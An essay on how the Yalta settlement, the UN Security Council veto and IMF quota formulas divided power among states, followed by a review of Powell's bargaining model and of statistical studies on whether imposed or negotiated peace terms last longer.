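Yalta came up often in 2025, when President Donald Trump negotiated with Russia about ending its war against Ukraine. The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft asked in *Foreign Affairs* that March whether the talks could become a new Yalta that divided the world into spheres of influence. Critics made the comparison again in August, when Trump met Vladimir Putin in Alaska without Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They used "Yalta" mainly to mean great powers deciding a smaller country's future in its absence.

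Putin praised Yalta at the United Nations in 2015, saying that the system created there had saved the world from large-scale upheavals. He and his critics can both cite the years from 1945 to 1989, because he was describing peace among the great powers and his critics are describing what happened to the countries between them.

The comparison with Ukraine is weaker on the military facts. In February 1945 the Red Army held nearly all of Poland, and the Polish government in London had no army there that could stop it. In 2025 Ukraine's army still held most of its country. Washington could put great pressure on Ukraine by withholding weapons and intelligence, but it could not hand over territory that Ukrainian soldiers were defending.

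## The Security Council veto and IMF quotas

The wartime Allies also wrote their relative power into the voting rules of two new institutions. Five states received permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, with vetoes that nobody can take away without their consent. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, each member received votes mainly according to its quota, the amount it pays in, and the members agreed to review the quotas regularly. Both institutions have lasted more than eighty years, while the Washington naval ratios lasted less than fifteen. Together they allow a comparison between the Council's nearly fixed weights and the IMF's adjustable ones.

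### The Yalta formula

Almost every decision in the League of Nations required the agreement of all members present, so each had a veto. James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts as many as fifteen vetoes in the League's Council and fifty-eight in its Assembly. The planners of the United Nations wanted far fewer, and the American, British, Soviet and Chinese leaders all thought the great powers should have them.

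The three powers disagreed about whether a great power could vote on a dispute to which it was a party. Stalin insisted that it could. The League had expelled the Soviet Union over its war with Finland, and he could expect few friends on the new Council. The Americans and British at first wanted parties to abstain. But in January 1945 Roosevelt was worrying that the United States would be unable to vote if a quarrel between it and Mexico came before the Council.

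At Yalta the three leaders accepted a compromise for a Council of eleven members, five of them permanent.

| Decision | Votes needed | A permanent member that is a party to the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Any seven | Votes, but has no veto |
| Peaceful settlement of a dispute | Seven, including the permanent members that are not parties | Must abstain |
| Sanctions or force | Seven, including all five permanent members | Votes and can veto |

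James rejects the common story that Stalin forced the veto on reluctant allies. The evidence supports him, since Truman later wrote that the US Senate would not have passed any arrangement without a veto.

Even at the start, voting rights on the Security Council were not proportional to power. France and China were much weaker than the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union in 1945, but all five received the same veto. Britain wanted France as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe and as a fellow colonial power, while the United States wanted China as a counterweight in Asia. Stalin would have preferred only two vetoes, and Roosevelt for a time considered giving Brazil a sixth. James thinks the United Nations could not have existed without vetoes for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, but that those for France and China were optional.

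With the veto, the five permanent members of the original Security Council had 98.7% of the voting power on matters subject to it, and the six elected members shared the other 1.3%. These figures use the Shapley–Shubik index, with which political scientists often measure voting power. They suppose that members join a motion one at a time in random order, and count how often each member's vote is the one that makes the motion pass.

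### Objections at San Francisco

About fifty delegations met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to finish the UN Charter. Herbert Evatt, an Australian delegate, led the opposition to the veto. He could accept it for military action, because the great powers would have to do the fighting, but not for the peaceful settlement of disputes. A cable home, *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), explained that one great power with no part in a dispute could stop the Council from helping to settle it, even if the other ten members and both parties wanted help. Fourteen countries strongly supported Australia on this point, while only five supported the conference's four sponsors (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) in opposing Australia.

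On 22 May the smaller states sent the sponsors a list of questions about what the veto covered. The Soviet Union claimed that it covered even the discussion of a dispute. The United States would not accept this, and Harry Hopkins, an American envoy in Moscow to talk about Poland, raised it with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin called the matter insignificant and gave way. The smaller states kept the right to have the Council discuss a dispute, largely because the great powers had disagreed.

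In their joint answer to the questions, the sponsors argued that the veto was not new. According to minutes published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, a draft of the answer pointed out that the League's permanent members had always had one. But every other member of the League had one too, so the argument did not address the objection.

The smaller states won nothing else on the veto. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but could also say they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up a copy in front of them. The committee approved the voting formula by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. Most delegations therefore consented, but their only alternative was to have no Charter.

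Evatt had also warned that the great powers would have a "right of veto in perpetuity", because they could veto amendments. Under *Chapter XVIII* of the UN Charter, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly, where every member has one vote. Two-thirds of the members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members, so each of the five can block any change to its own status.

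As a concession, the smaller states obtained a clause that made it easier to call a conference to review the Charter after ten years. Finkelstein's *Reviewing the United Nations Charter* traces the clause to resentment of "permanent inferiority". The American delegate John Foster Dulles, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Momentum Finally to Change the UN Charter*, said that the Charter would not have won acceptance without it. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold the conference at an appropriate time, but it never set a date. The World Federalist Movement's *Reviving Article 109* campaigns for a conference now, and correctly notes that the five permanent members cannot stop other states from calling it. They could still refuse to ratify its proposals.

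### What has changed since 1945

Decolonization more than doubled the membership of the United Nations by the early 1960s, and the new African and Asian members wanted more seats on the Council. In 1963 the Assembly voted to increase the elected members from six to ten and the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. Of the permanent members, only China voted in favor, while France and the Soviet Union voted against and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five ratified the amendment by 1965, which suggests that a large majority can put pressure on a permanent member if the change does not affect its veto.

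India's envoy to the United Nations, Parvathaneni Harish, argues that this enlargement strengthened the permanent members. The New Indian Express' *India says new permanent UN Security Council members without veto* reports his reasoning that the ratio of permanent to elected members went from 5:6 to 5:10. By the Shapley–Shubik index, however, the permanent members lost a little voting power. The elected members' combined share rose from 1.3% to 1.9%, although each elected member's share fell slightly.

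Two permanent seats have changed hands without an amendment to the Charter, which still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members. In 1971 the Assembly recognized the People's Republic as the only representative of China and removed the Nationalist government, which had ruled only Taiwan and some smaller islands since 1949. The United States opposed this but had no veto in the Assembly. In December 1991 Russia took over the seat of the dissolving Soviet Union, and no member objected at the time. In both cases governments avoided the amendment rule by treating the change as a question of who represented an existing member.

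The members have also softened the veto by interpretation. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but states came to accept that an absence or abstention does not block a decision. Under this reading, the Council passed resolutions on the Korean War in June and July 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting it because the People's Republic did not have China's seat. The Soviet delegate returned in August. Later that year the Assembly adopted a procedure for recommending action when a veto blocks the Council. Since April 2022 it has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto. These debates can embarrass the government that cast the veto but cannot overturn it. The Assembly had held 21 of them by October 2026, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis'* (2026).

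### Reform of the Council in 2026

On 28 July 2026 the Assembly carried over its negotiations on Council reform to another session. India's envoy, Harish, complained that seventeen rounds had produced no result, as Business Standard's *UNSC reform process cannot be held hostage by divisive interests* reports. India wants to negotiate over a written draft with fixed deadlines. China prefers the present talks, and in Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026) its envoy called them "the only legitimate platform" and insisted on consensus. Harish called this another veto in disguise, because a consensus rule lets any participant block an outcome.

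The five permanent members are an obstacle to Security Council reform. The General Assembly's outgoing president, Annalena Baerbock, admitted in September that their agreement was "not really realistic" (Louis, 2026, *UNGA President sees some progress towards UNSC reform*).

The states without permanent seats also disagree with one another. India, Brazil, Germany and Japan want permanent seats, while a group led by Pakistan and Italy opposes any new permanent member. India says new permanent members must have a veto as long as any member has one. Pakistan wants to abolish the veto or at least restrict it severely. Even if the permanent members agreed to give up some of their power, the other states would still have to decide who should get it.

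### Mikesell's formula

Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who wrote the formula for calculating each IMF member's share, later explained that his superior had chosen the main results first. A formula that was neutral, rather than one that only appeared so, could have helped the IMF's founders avoid some of these arguments.

In April 1943 Harry Dexter White, who was in charge of the American plan for the Fund, asked Mikesell for a formula based on national income, gold and dollar holdings, and foreign trade. White wanted the quotas to total about $10 billion and the four largest to go to the main military allies, in an order that Roosevelt had approved. He did not care how much weight each variable received.

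Mikesell worked for four days with a desk calculator and tried dozens of combinations. He arrived at:

quota = (0.02Y + 0.05G + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

Here Y is national income, G is gold and dollar holdings, M is average imports, V is the largest variation in exports, and X is average exports. Suppose a country had an income of $10 billion, holdings, imports and exports of $1 billion each, and an export variation of $500 million. The first bracket would come to $400 million and the second to 1.1, giving a quota of $440 million.

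The table compares White's instructions, the formula's results, and the list that a committee approved at the Bretton Woods conference in July 1944. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Country | White's instruction | Formula | Committee's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 2,900 | 2,900 | 2,750 |
| Britain | About half the American quota | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Soviet Union | Just under Britain | 763 | 1,200 |
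| China | Somewhat less than the Soviet Union | 350 | 550 |
| France | None | 700–800 | 450 |

Few countries had official income figures, and Mikesell admitted adjusting some of his estimates to suit the intended quotas. But he could not find a plausible way to put China ahead of France, so the first Treasury memorandum left France out. Later lists changed the numbers by hand. A formula with adjustable weights and uncertain data can support a wide range of results, though here the data did impose some limits.

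White told Mikesell not to reveal the formula at the conference. When delegates asked how he had reached the quotas, Mikesell talked for twenty minutes and tried to make the process sound scientific. The French delegate Pierre Mendès-France demanded to know why his country ranked below China. Mendès-France was furious when the US Treasury secretary told him that Roosevelt had promised China fourth place.

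The Soviet Union signed the final act of the Bretton Woods conference but never joined the IMF, even though it was given a quota 57% larger than the formula had produced. Mikesell suspected that Soviet leaders feared officials who worked with the West would become disloyal.

### How quotas determine votes

Each IMF member has one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs), the Fund's unit of account, in its quota. The American quota of about 83 billion SDRs carries about 830,000 votes. Every member also receives the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5% of the total and slightly raise small countries' share.

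A quota also affects how much a member must pay in and how much it can borrow. Mikesell thought it illogical to use one number for all these purposes. Some governments at Bretton Woods, including South Africa's and Venezuela's, asked for small quotas because they would have to pay part of them in gold. Unlike a veto on the Council, which requires no extra payment, more influence in the Fund requires a larger contribution, so a member does not always want as much as it can get.

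The Fund must review quotas at least every five years, and the reviews have allowed large changes. The United States had 31% of the quotas assigned at Bretton Woods and now has about 17%. Japan, an enemy of the Allies in 1944, joined in 1952 and now has the second-largest quota, but it has no permanent seat on the Security Council.

The adjustment has lagged far behind China's growth. *Прагът от 15 процента*, a Bulgarian commentary from Pogled.info, is the source for the table's American share of votes and its first output figures for the United States and China. The output shares are for 2025, and the other figures are approximate.

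| Country | IMF votes | World output, adjusted for prices | World output, at market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 14.8% | 26% |
| China | 6.1% | 19.6% | 17% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 3% | 4% |

China has too few IMF votes for its share of world output, and Japan has too many, whether output is measured at market exchange rates or adjusted for differences in prices between countries. The United States has far too few by the first measure but slightly too many by the second.

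The choice of output measure matters because a change in quotas needs 85% of the votes. The other members together hold 83.5%, so the United States can block any change. If votes matched price-adjusted output, its share would fall just below 15% and it would lose this veto, while China would gain one. If votes matched output at market exchange rates, both countries would have a veto. The present formula gives half its weight to a blend of the two measures and the rest to openness, economic variability and reserves. Negotiators use its results as a non-binding guide.

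The members have protected the American veto before. As the American voting share fell toward 20% in the 1970s, they raised the majority needed to amend the Fund's charter from 80% to 85%. The voting weights can be adjusted, but the United States has had the power to block an adjustment since the Fund began.

### The reforms of 2010 and 2023

In December 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to double total quotas and move about six percentage points of quota share to fast-growing economies. China's share would rise from 4% to more than 6%, and the United States would keep its veto. Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform* notes that the US Congress took more than five years to approve the reform. It came into force on 26 January 2016.

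The next increase did not change the shares. In December 2023, at the end of the sixteenth review, members approved a 50% rise in every quota. Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* reports that the decision was not unanimous and that many countries had wanted to redistribute votes. The members acknowledged that realigning the shares was urgent and asked the Fund's executive board to find possible approaches by June 2025.

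Even the equal increase has stalled, because it also needs American consent. The Fund has repeatedly extended the deadline for consent. IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) moved it to 15 May 2026, and the Fund considered another extension that month. According to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026), the US government was still seeking approval from Congress in October 2026 and wanted any realignment to be based on a new formula. The IMF has published guiding principles for the seventeenth review, and its members have agreed to work on a new formula, but they have not agreed on new shares.

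American and other Western officials say there is no consensus on realignment and that China lacks transparency, according to The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*. Asking a large lender for transparency is reasonable, but a government that would lose votes under almost any realignment also has an obvious interest in delaying it.

### Why members have stayed

States can leave both institutions. An IMF member can withdraw simply by giving written notice, as Poland did in 1950 and Cuba in 1964. The UN Charter does not mention withdrawal, but Indonesia left the United Nations in January 1965 in protest at Malaysia's election to the Security Council. It left the IMF later that year and returned to both after a change of leadership. Poland also eventually rejoined the IMF. Unhappy members still lack an attractive alternative, because a state that leaves alone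 gives up its vote and its access to loans while the other members carry on without it.

The veto removes one of the main reasons for the strongest states to leave the United Nations. Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League of Nations after clashing with it, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can block a decision it dislikes and stay. None of the five permanent members has left. The United States has, however, withdrawn from the World Health Organization, where it has no veto, though it also had other complaints. This stability harms the people who most need the Council's help. James cites research that links vetoes, or the threat of them, to the Council's failure to respond to mass atrocities.

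Members also act outside the institutions when the voting rules hinder them. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's authorization, and the United States led the invasion of Iraq in 2003 without a new resolution. China proposed a new Asian development bank in 2013, while Congress was holding up the 2010 IMF reform. The bank opened in January 2016. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed in 2014 to lend each other currency reserves in a crisis. TRT World's *BRICS finance ministers make unified proposal for IMF reforms* reports that the group, since enlarged, demanded new IMF quotas while planning its own loan-guarantee scheme.

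These outlets probably help the institutions survive, because a rising state can pursue some of its aims elsewhere while it waits for a larger share. They also mean that the votes decide less. If an institution controlled everything its members did, a member with an outdated share would have no such outlet and much more reason to fight the institution.

The alternatives also depend partly on the IMF. Under the 2014 agreement, a country can borrow only 30% of its maximum without an IMF program. The five governments evidently trusted the Fund's judgment of borrowers, or at least found it useful, even though they objected to how it distributed votes.

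### Acceptance and the lack of an alternative

Most current members of the United Nations had no part in designing the veto. The organization had 51 founding members and now has 193, including dozens of states that were colonies in 1945. The states that joined later accepted the Charter but could not negotiate its terms. According to allAfrica's *Reform, or Lose Trust* (2026), many governments said at the General Assembly's debate in September 2026 that the United Nations could remain credible only if its institutions reflected the present century.

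States that object to how these institutions divide power still seem to value them. India calls the Council unfair but is campaigning for an elected seat in 2028–29. Mandeng reports that some countries think a state with too small a quota will stop engaging and work outside the existing system. China has partly done so, but it has also raised its funding of multilateral development institutions tenfold since 2010, while its share of World Bank votes remains around 6%. Members would be unlikely to work so hard for influence inside these institutions if they stayed only because they had nowhere else to go.

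Perceived legitimacy would require governments to accept the weights on principle, and it is hard to find one that does. China's policy is a useful test because it has a veto at the United Nations but not at the IMF. In July 2026 it insisted that Council reform proceed by consensus, while India was asking for deadlines. In October, according to Pogled.info, the governor of China's central bank asked the IMF for fixed deadlines and an immediate revision of the quota formula.

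## What statistical studies find about imposed peace terms

The settlements from Vienna to the IMF differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much the shares themselves mattered. Political scientists have looked for more general answers by modeling when a state prefers war to its present share, and by measuring how long peace lasted after hundreds or thousands of conflicts. The best-known model supports dividing roughly in proportion to power. The statistical studies mostly examine who wrote the terms, and several find that peace lasts longest when one side has won or has dictated the terms.

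### When a state prefers war to its share

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, modeled two states bargaining over territory. They take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's offer or attacks, and the winner of a war takes everything.

Let q be the share of the territory that the first state already holds, and p its chance of winning a war. War costs the first state c₁ and the second c₂, measured as fractions of the value of the whole territory. If the states value every additional piece of territory equally, the first expects p − c₁ from a war and the second expects 1 − p − c₂. Neither wants to fight as long as

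p − c₁ ≤ q ≤ p + c₂

Suppose the first state would win a war with probability 0.7, and the war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the total at stake. The first state can expect 0.6 from fighting. The second can expect 0.2, so it prefers peace as long as the first holds no more than 0.8. Both therefore prefer peace if the first state's share is between 0.6 and 0.8. The proportional share of 0.7 is in the middle of this range, but 0.62 would keep the peace just as well. The range is as wide as the damage to both sides combined, so when war is very destructive, the shares can differ greatly from relative strength before either side wants to fight.

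Suppose a treaty permanently fixes the first state's share at 0.7. The treaty is safe only while that state's chance of winning a war stays between 0.6 and 0.8. If the chance falls to 0.5, the second state can expect 0.4 from a war but holds only 0.3. If it rises to 0.9, the first state can expect 0.8 but holds only 0.7.

Even then, the states in Powell's model can avoid war. If each state knows what a war would cost the other, the satisfied state offers the dissatisfied one just enough to prevent an attack. In the last example, the satisfied state would let the first state's share rise to 0.8. War breaks out only when the satisfied state is unsure of the other's costs. A generous offer is safer but gives away more territory, so the satisfied state often risks a smaller one.

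For example, suppose state A holds 0.4 of the territory but would win a war against state B with probability 0.9, and B thinks A's costs of war are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. B could rule out an attack by offering A 0.9 of the territory, but B would keep only 0.1. If a war would cost B 0.2, B does best on average by offering 0.5, even though there is a 40% chance that A will reject this and attack.

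The two states in this example agree completely about who would probably win, but in Powell's model that is not enough to prevent war, because each side also needs to know how much the other is willing to suffer. Many writers on war have instead assumed that states fight because they disagree about the odds, and Scott Alexander's two AIs avoid a war because they agree on them.

When each side's costs could be anything from 0 to 1, the risk of war depends only on the gap between p and q. For gaps up to one half, Powell's formula for the risk is the gap minus its square.

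| Gap between share of territory and chance of winning | Risk of war |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 21% |
| 0.5 or more | 25% |

The exact percentages depend on the assumption about costs. For example, if both states knew that a war would cost each of them at least 0.1, the risk would be zero for any gap smaller than 0.1. But Powell shows that the risk is always lowest when shares match power, unless a state likes taking risks.

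This result contradicts two older theories: that war is least likely between equally strong states, and that it is least likely when one state is much stronger than its rival. In Powell's model, two equally strong states run no risk of war if each holds half of the territory. If one of them holds two-thirds, the risk is about 14%. Two states of very unequal strength can also run no risk of war if the territory is divided in proportion to their strength.

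Powell acknowledges the model's limits. With only two states, it leaves out coalitions like the one that stopped Prussia from taking all of Saxony in 1815. It also assumes that power never changes and that gaining territory does not make a state stronger. So the model shows that a fixed share of 0.7 would be risky if p were 0.9, but it cannot show what the states would do if they expected power to shift to that level.

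Powell (2006) concluded in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war. Suppose two states are dividing a benefit worth 1 a year, and one of them has an even chance of winning a war today but only a 10% chance from next year on. The result of a war would be permanent, and fighting would reduce each side's return by 0.1 a year. By fighting now, the declining state can expect 0.4 a year. If it waits, its rival will be able to insist on at least 0.8, leaving it with no more than 0.2. Even if the rival handed over everything this year, ten years of peace would bring the declining state at most 2.8, compared with 4 from fighting now. A promise of more in later years would not be credible.

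### What counts as imposed, and what counts as peace

Testing Powell's model directly would require data on both shares and power. Most statistical studies instead compare imposed settlements with negotiated ones, a distinction that the political scientist Zeev Maoz used in 1984. Researchers code a settlement as negotiated if both sides generally agree to it. Many disputes end with no settlement.

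Researchers also distinguish a dispute's settlement from its outcome, meaning who won. A state can win a border clash without dictating any terms, and two states can negotiate even after one has clearly lost.

This coding records who wrote the terms, not how generous they were. The victors largely dictated both the mild peace with France in 1814 and the much harsher Treaty of Versailles. Both imposed and negotiated settlements may give the loser a share that matches its strength or one that does not, so a finding that imposed settlements last longer than negotiated ones does not show that lopsided divisions last longer than proportional ones.

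Studies also define renewed conflict differently. In data on militarized disputes between states, a threat or display of force can count as the end of a period of peace. Some researchers count only wars, while others count any year in which fighting within a country kills at least 25 people.

How a study defines a conflict and its end can change the results. *Rethinking models of civil war settlement* repeated an earlier analysis in which guarantees of regional autonomy had appeared to make settlements more stable. Using a broader definition of conflict and a stricter test of when one had ended, it found that autonomy mattered much less.

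### Settlements between states

The largest of these studies found that peace lasted longest after imposed settlements. Quackenbush and Venteicher examined the periods of peace after 2,973 disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment, to study how long peace lasted after a settlement before a new dispute began. The outcome of the original dispute had no significant effect when they also considered the type of settlement.

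One possible explanation is that only the loser wants to change an imposed settlement, so the winner's threats are enough to protect it. After a compromise, both sides may hope for more, so each has to deter the other. The same difference may affect how trade influences peace. Between 1885 and 2000, more trade between former opponents was associated with longer peace after imposed settlements but had no overall effect after negotiated ones. A state that depends on trade has more to lose from a new conflict, but its partner can exploit that dependence by making new demands. An imposed settlement may leave fewer opportunities for such demands.

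Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail when they resulted from third-party pressure. Ceasefires lasted longer when the battles before them had consistently gone the same way. Their explanation is that peace is precarious when either side believes it could get better terms by fighting again.

This fits Powell's model well. When battles have consistent results, both sides learn roughly what another war would bring, so they can agree on terms that neither expects to improve by force. An outsider that stops a war early has not changed what either army could achieve, and its pressure may not last. A great power that forces a ceasefire on two smaller states is therefore in a very different position from a victor that dictates terms to an enemy it has just beaten, though people may call both results an imposed peace.

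Werner and Yuen also argue that getting the terms right may matter more than any rewards or penalties for enforcing them. Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) gives enforcement a larger role. She tested whether former enemies can make peace last by changing their incentives, reducing uncertainty about each other's intentions and managing accidents. Demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees by third parties, peacekeepers and joint commissions for resolving disputes all affected how long peace lasted, and stronger agreements lasted longer.

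One objection to Fortna's finding is that agreements merely reflect how likely war already was to resume. Two governments that have no wish to fight again may find it easy to agree on a demilitarized zone. Fortna controlled for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war had been and how strong the two sides were relative to each other, and the agreements still made a difference. This answers a simple version of the objection, but no set of controls can include everything the two governments knew about each other's plans.

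The two studies disagree less than they appear to. In Powell's terms, Werner and Yuen emphasize how close the shares are to what each side could win by fighting. Fortna emphasizes measures that make an attack costlier or less likely to succeed, which can widen the range of shares that both sides prefer to war. But such measures work only while somebody maintains them, as Germany's remilitarization of the Rhineland in 1936 illustrates.

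### How civil wars end

Researchers have also compared victories and negotiated settlements after civil wars. In *Ending Civil Wars*, Toft assembled data on 137 civil wars fought between 1940 and 2007. Each war averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. To exclude massacres, the stronger side had to have suffered at least 5% of the deaths. She counted a war as over only after five years without violence.

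Of the 113 wars that had ended by the end of 1999, 79 ended in victory for one side, 22 in a negotiated settlement and 12 in a ceasefire or stalemate. *Rethinking Rebellions*, a Belfer Center policy brief, reports that wars that ended in a negotiated settlement were twice as likely to restart as those that ended in victory. Fighting resumed after 17% of government victories and 6% of rebel victories.

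Toft's explanation is that a lasting peace requires both threats and benefits. Any victor keeps an army that can punish a new revolt. Victorious rebels also have more reason to offer the population benefits, because they need support at home and acceptance from other governments, which tend to dislike the overthrow of existing ones. Negotiators usually promise plenty of benefits but few credible penalties for breaking the agreement. Toft recommends paying more attention to reforming armies and police forces during negotiations, so that a settlement also includes credible threats. She does not conclude that outsiders should simply help rebels win.

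Her comparison includes only 22 negotiated settlements, so one more relapse would raise their relapse rate by more than four percentage points. About two-thirds of these settlements came in the 1990s, while victories were the most common outcome in every earlier decade. The comparison is therefore partly between the Cold War and the years after it, when the superpowers had stopped arming many of the combatants.

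Caplan and Hoeffler's *Why peace endures* avoids that problem by covering only conflicts that ended between 1990 and 2013. It also includes much smaller conflicts, with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, for a total of 205 periods of peace. About half of these broke down within twelve years. The table compares the risk of breakdown after different endings, adjusting for each conflict's length and death toll.

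| How the conflict ended | Periods of peace | Risk of breakdown, relative to victory |
|---|---|---|
| Victory | 39 | 1 |
| Peace agreement | 31 | 2.1 |
| Ceasefire | 41 | 3.6 |
| Little or no fighting, or one side ceased to exist | 94 | 4.1 |

When Caplan and Hoeffler combined peace agreements and ceasefires, the risk was 2.76 times the risk after a victory. That is 176% higher, although their text gives 276%. The difference is large, but it depends on the sample. Data on whether conflicts were ethnic were missing for many cases, so including this factor reduced the sample to 131 periods of peace, and the difference was no longer significant. It was also not significant when they ran their original analysis, without the ethnic factor, on the smaller sample, so the loss of cases was probably responsible.

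Their findings on rebels also point in the opposite direction from Toft's. Peace seemed to last longer after government victories than after rebel ones, although the evidence was weak and included only nine rebel victories. Neither study supports confident claims about which kind of winner keeps the peace better. *Beyond Victory and Peace*, a conference paper from April 2026, took up the broader question of how different endings affect the chance of relapse, and it is unlikely to settle that question either.

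Caplan and Hoeffler found that a settlement was 167% more likely to break down than a victory without United Nations peacekeepers, but about 44% less likely to with them. If this is right, negotiated settlements after civil wars break down largely because they are poorly enforced. Rebels who give up their weapons have little protection if the government breaks its promises, while two states that make peace usually keep their armies. But only 20 of the settlements had peacekeepers, and the United Nations may have sent them to countries where it expected to succeed.

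### Whether fair terms last longer

Fairness plays no part in Powell's model, since each state accepts any terms that are better for it than fighting. In *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, Druckman and Albin tested whether fairness also matters. They coded how central each of four principles was to the main terms of sixteen peace agreements from the early 1990s: equality, proportionality, compensation for past harm, and need. They then rated how well the parties carried out each agreement over five years, a broader measure than whether fighting resumed.

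Before the study, there were plausible arguments on both sides. Fair terms might build trust and give every party a reason to comply. But the parties might disagree about what fairness required, and commitments to principle could make compromise harder. A party might also appeal to fairness only to get terms that suited it.

Fairness played a limited role in these results. Agreements did worse in difficult conflicts, but less so when principles of justice were central to the terms. Equality accounted for most of this benefit. Albin and Druckman report in *The Role of justice in negotiation* that the difficulty of the conflict had the strongest effect on whether an agreement lasted. Earlier researchers had linked such difficulty to groups trying to wreck the agreement, resources that fighters could seize, and hostile neighboring states.

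Albin and Druckman (2012), in *Equality Matters*, found that agreements based on equality lasted longer, but agreements based on the other principles they studied did not. Fair negotiating procedures were closely associated with equal terms. Equality also explained the connection between fair procedures and durability, whether or not the parties were equally powerful.

The finding that equality helped and proportionality did not counts less against dividing by power than it seems to, because Druckman and Albin do not define proportionality by military strength. They illustrate it with an environmental treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required industrialized countries to cut their emissions in proportion to what they had emitted in 1986. Some forms of equality also allow very unequal shares. For example, both sides' soldiers can get the same amnesty while one side keeps most of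 the territory.

Two sides of unequal strength can both prefer an equal split to war if war is destructive enough. Suppose one side would win with probability 0.6, and war would do each side damage equal to 0.15 of the value of what is being divided. Both sides would then prefer any settlement that gives the stronger side between 0.45 and 0.75, which includes an equal split. If an equal split is also easy to recognize and to defend in public, it may be a better choice than a 60-40 split, which could lead to arguments about who is stronger.

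Sixteen agreements are too few to establish that equal terms make agreements last. Parties that already trust each other may also be more willing to accept equal terms, so trust could explain both the equality and the durability. Still, these studies examine what the agreements contained, which a comparison of imposed and negotiated settlements can leave out.

### Losers who cannot fight again

Perhaps the most serious objection to the case for imposed terms is that victors can usually dictate terms only after winning decisively. A badly beaten loser may be unable to start another war, whatever the terms. Toft credits the political scientist Robert Wagner with this explanation of why victories in civil wars last.

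A hypothetical example shows how comparing imposed and negotiated settlements could mislead. Suppose 100 wars end decisively and 100 indecisively, and fighting resumes after 10% of the decisive wars and 40% of the indecisive ones, regardless of the terms. Victors impose a settlement after 80 of the decisive wars and 20 of the indecisive ones, and the rest end in negotiation. Fighting would then resume after 16 of the 100 imposed settlements and 34 of the 100 negotiated ones. Negotiated settlements would appear more than twice as dangerous, even though the type of settlement had no effect.

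Wars that end in imposed terms differ from other wars before anyone writes a treaty, which statisticians call a selection problem. Quackenbush and Venteicher's results partly address this. The outcome of a dispute did not predict how long peace lasted, as it should have if winning were the whole explanation. But a victory that lets a state dictate terms is probably more complete than one that does not, so the type of settlement may still reflect how badly the loser was beaten.

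The bias can also work the other way, because governments may insist on the strongest safeguards in the conflicts they expect to be hardest to control. That would make good safeguards look ineffective. In her later book, *Peace Time*, Fortna considers what besides the agreement affects the prospects for peace, and where states are likely to adopt strong ceasefires.

The most extreme imposed terms can disappear from the data. After Japan annexed Korea in 1910, a study of conflicts between states could not include any new conflict between the two, because Korea was no longer a state. Standard lists of independent states also omit Germany and Japan for the years after 1945 when the Allies governed or occupied them. Researchers studying whether total defeat produces lasting peace therefore have to decide how to treat countries that had no government of their own that could break the peace.

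A loser's weakness may also be temporary. Averages over thousands of disputes, many of them minor, are a poor guide to the rare cases in which a defeated great power recovers, as Germany did after Versailles. In Powell's terms, a settlement can look stable for years while the gap between shares and power widens.

### Peace without acceptance

Most of these studies cannot distinguish a peace that people accept from one they dare not challenge. Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* openly defines peace as only the absence of war. Caplan and Hoeffler use a similar definition and give examples of what it misses. Violence in East Timor in 2006 killed 38 people and drove 150,000 from their homes, but the standard data set does not record it as an armed conflict, perhaps because no formally organized group opposed the government. The data set also omits the 1972 purges in Burundi, which many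 analysts consider an important part of that country's cycle of violence.

Toft's research shows that peace does not necessarily mean acceptance. According to the Belfer Center, most civil wars that governments won did not restart, but repression tended to continue afterward. A government that arrests its opponents before they can organize may have a long peace by this measure. The Soviet bloc after 1945 would also look fairly peaceful in a count of wars, although people there rose against their governments several times.

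The research on fair terms does not measure perceived legitimacy either. Druckman and Albin chose principles they could identify in the text of an agreement without knowing what the parties thought of it. This made their coding more reliable, but people may feel cheated by a treaty whose terms promise equality. To learn whether people felt obliged to comply, researchers would need something like surveys, which do not exist for most of the wars in these data sets.

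### The missing measure of shares

Few of these studies compare what each side received with what it could have won, so most do not directly test whether dividing by power keeps the peace. Powell saw the same gap in earlier research on whether equal or unequal power leads to war. Some researchers had found equal power safer and others more dangerous, and he thought this was partly because they generally ignored the shares states already held. If strong states usually hold more to begin with, leaving this out will distort estimates of the effect of strength.

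He had no good way to fill the gap. One existing measure of states' satisfaction with their position amounted, in the simplest case, to assuming that every pair of states started with equal shares. A direct test would need estimates of each side's chance of winning and its share of whatever was in dispute. These are hard to make even for a settlement as well documented as Vienna. Researchers would also have to repeat them every few years, since a share that was proportional at signing may not stay that way.

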